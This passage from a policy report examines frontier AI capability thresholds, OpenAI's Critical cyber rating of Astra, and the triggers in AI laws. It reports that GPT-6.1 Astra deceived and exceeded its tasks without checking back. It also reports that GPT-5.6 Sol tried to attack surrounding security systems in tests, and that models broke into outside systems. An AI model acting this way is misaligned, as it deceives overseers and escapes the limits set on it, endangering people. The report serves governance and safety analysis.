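| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
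| AI self-improvement | Is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model can cross most of these thresholds without being AGI. The exception is the Critical threshold for self-improvement, because a system that could replace a company's researchers would be close to AGI by most definitions. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a High threshold. For a model that reaches a Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, which covers internal use.

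OpenAI also starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. This follows the lead-time rule, but the framework doesn't specify how far in advance the work should begin, so "likely to cross" could mean one eighth of the way to the threshold or nine tenths.

Anthropic's framework has worked similarly. In May 2025, the company introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. Its separate threshold for faster AI research does not require AGI either. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold by expectation.

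The thresholds are hard to apply because words like "meaningful help" are vague. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, left it unclear whether AI helped. A company could honestly conclude from those results that its model was below the High threshold, above it or impossible to place. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out that its model has crossed the threshold doesn't need certainty, but it is more likely to raise false alarms.

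### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

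It confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a particular web page. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating. AISI considers this rating consistent with both models' success on its hardest simulated network.

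In this case, OpenAI acted before it had proof, and the proof arrived within a month. But the release came only four weeks after the warning. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, a developer that needs four weeks to prepare can wait until its models reach 87% of the dangerous level, while one that needs a year has to start at 17%. Four weeks was enough for OpenAI largely because it had begun earlier. Coulton (2025) reported in a short Bloomberg item that the company was already planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. It had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and this lower threshold gave it about six months' notice of the higher one.

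The April 2025 framework called for a halt to further development of any Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had judged its safeguards adequate and had restarted the large training run on 28 August, so the rule never forced a complete halt. OpenAI made that judgment about a model it had built, had mostly tested itself and stood to profit from releasing.

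In published results, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used known tricks for getting forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting help at least once. OpenAI therefore has other defences, including monitoring across conversations and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

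Companies with similar models can reach different conclusions about how much caution they need. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pauses days after Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6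 Astra at working without human help.

A capability threshold alone would not explain this decision, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had already reached the highest cyber rating. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, and one of them was the model's own behaviour. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI produced it only weeks later.

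A model's behaviour matters more as its abilities grow. A model that exceeds its instructions once in 1,000 tasks may be a nuisance if it can only edit documents, but could be dangerous if it can break into most company networks. Near-AGI systems will therefore probably need tests of both what they can do and what they tend to do when their instructions don't set exact limits.

Users seem to have lost fairly little from the decision, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The benefit is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the harm an unreleased model would have done. Shelving the model also did not remove every risk, since staff had already been testing it and OpenAI could have kept using it internally. In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents during that use, then based new tests on the failures it had seen.

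On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI proposed moving the safety decision earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. These documents would have to rely on forecasts, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

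### What the laws use as a trigger

A law could in principle apply only to AGI, but it would have to define the term. Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that a legal definition should cover the cases that need regulation without covering many that don't. It should also be precise, easy to understand and practical to apply, and it should still work when the technology changes. Schuett concludes that even "artificial intelligence" fails the most important of these requirements and recommends that laws refer to specific risks and their causes.

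"AGI" would also be a poor legal threshold, because people define the term too differently and a law that applied only to AGI would miss dangerous systems that fell short of it. None of the four main laws uses the term.

| Law | Main trigger | Role of tested ability |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations of training compute, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers set and publish their own thresholds |
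| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar compute and revenue thresholds | Large developers publish safety frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors examine these developers each year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities |

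Computing power does well on several of Schuett's criteria. Developers can calculate it, and they know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The EU requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its computing threshold. Tests of a model's abilities can't give that much warning, because a model can't be tested until it exists.

All four laws should therefore cover a system like GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from a company with revenue far above $500 million and almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations to train. They cover other dangerous systems less reliably.

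One gap comes from better algorithms, which cut the computing needed for the same result to about a third each year, according to Genewein and colleagues. If a model needs just over 10^26 operations today, an equally capable one will need about 3 × 10^25 a year from now, which is below California's threshold. After about two years, the number will also fall below the EU's threshold, and the EU's law will then apply in full only if the Commission designates the model.

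Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but a start-up with hardly any customers could train a model that is excellent at hacking. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028. This delay could matter because an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Smaller developers above California's compute threshold still have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but don't have to publish a safety framework.

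Models that a company uses only internally are another difficult case. SB 53 applies once a developer begins training a large enough model, and large developers must give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's rules mostly cover models that companies put on the market. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

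Even when a law covers the right model, it may not require much. The state laws mainly make companies publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Companies largely choose their own risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria because lawmakers were increasingly relying on these documents to hold companies to account.

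Definitions of serious harm also differ widely. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's framework focuses on harms to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, although the company says its other safeguards address smaller harms. An AI-assisted attack that cost hospitals $5 billion would be well above California's threshold but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, acknowledges that the two sets of rules may define catastrophic risk differently.

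The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Because it can designate models by ability, the Act is the most likely of the four to cover a small, efficient and dangerous system. But the Commission first has to find out that the system exists, and if the developer has released the weights, criminals may already have a copy.
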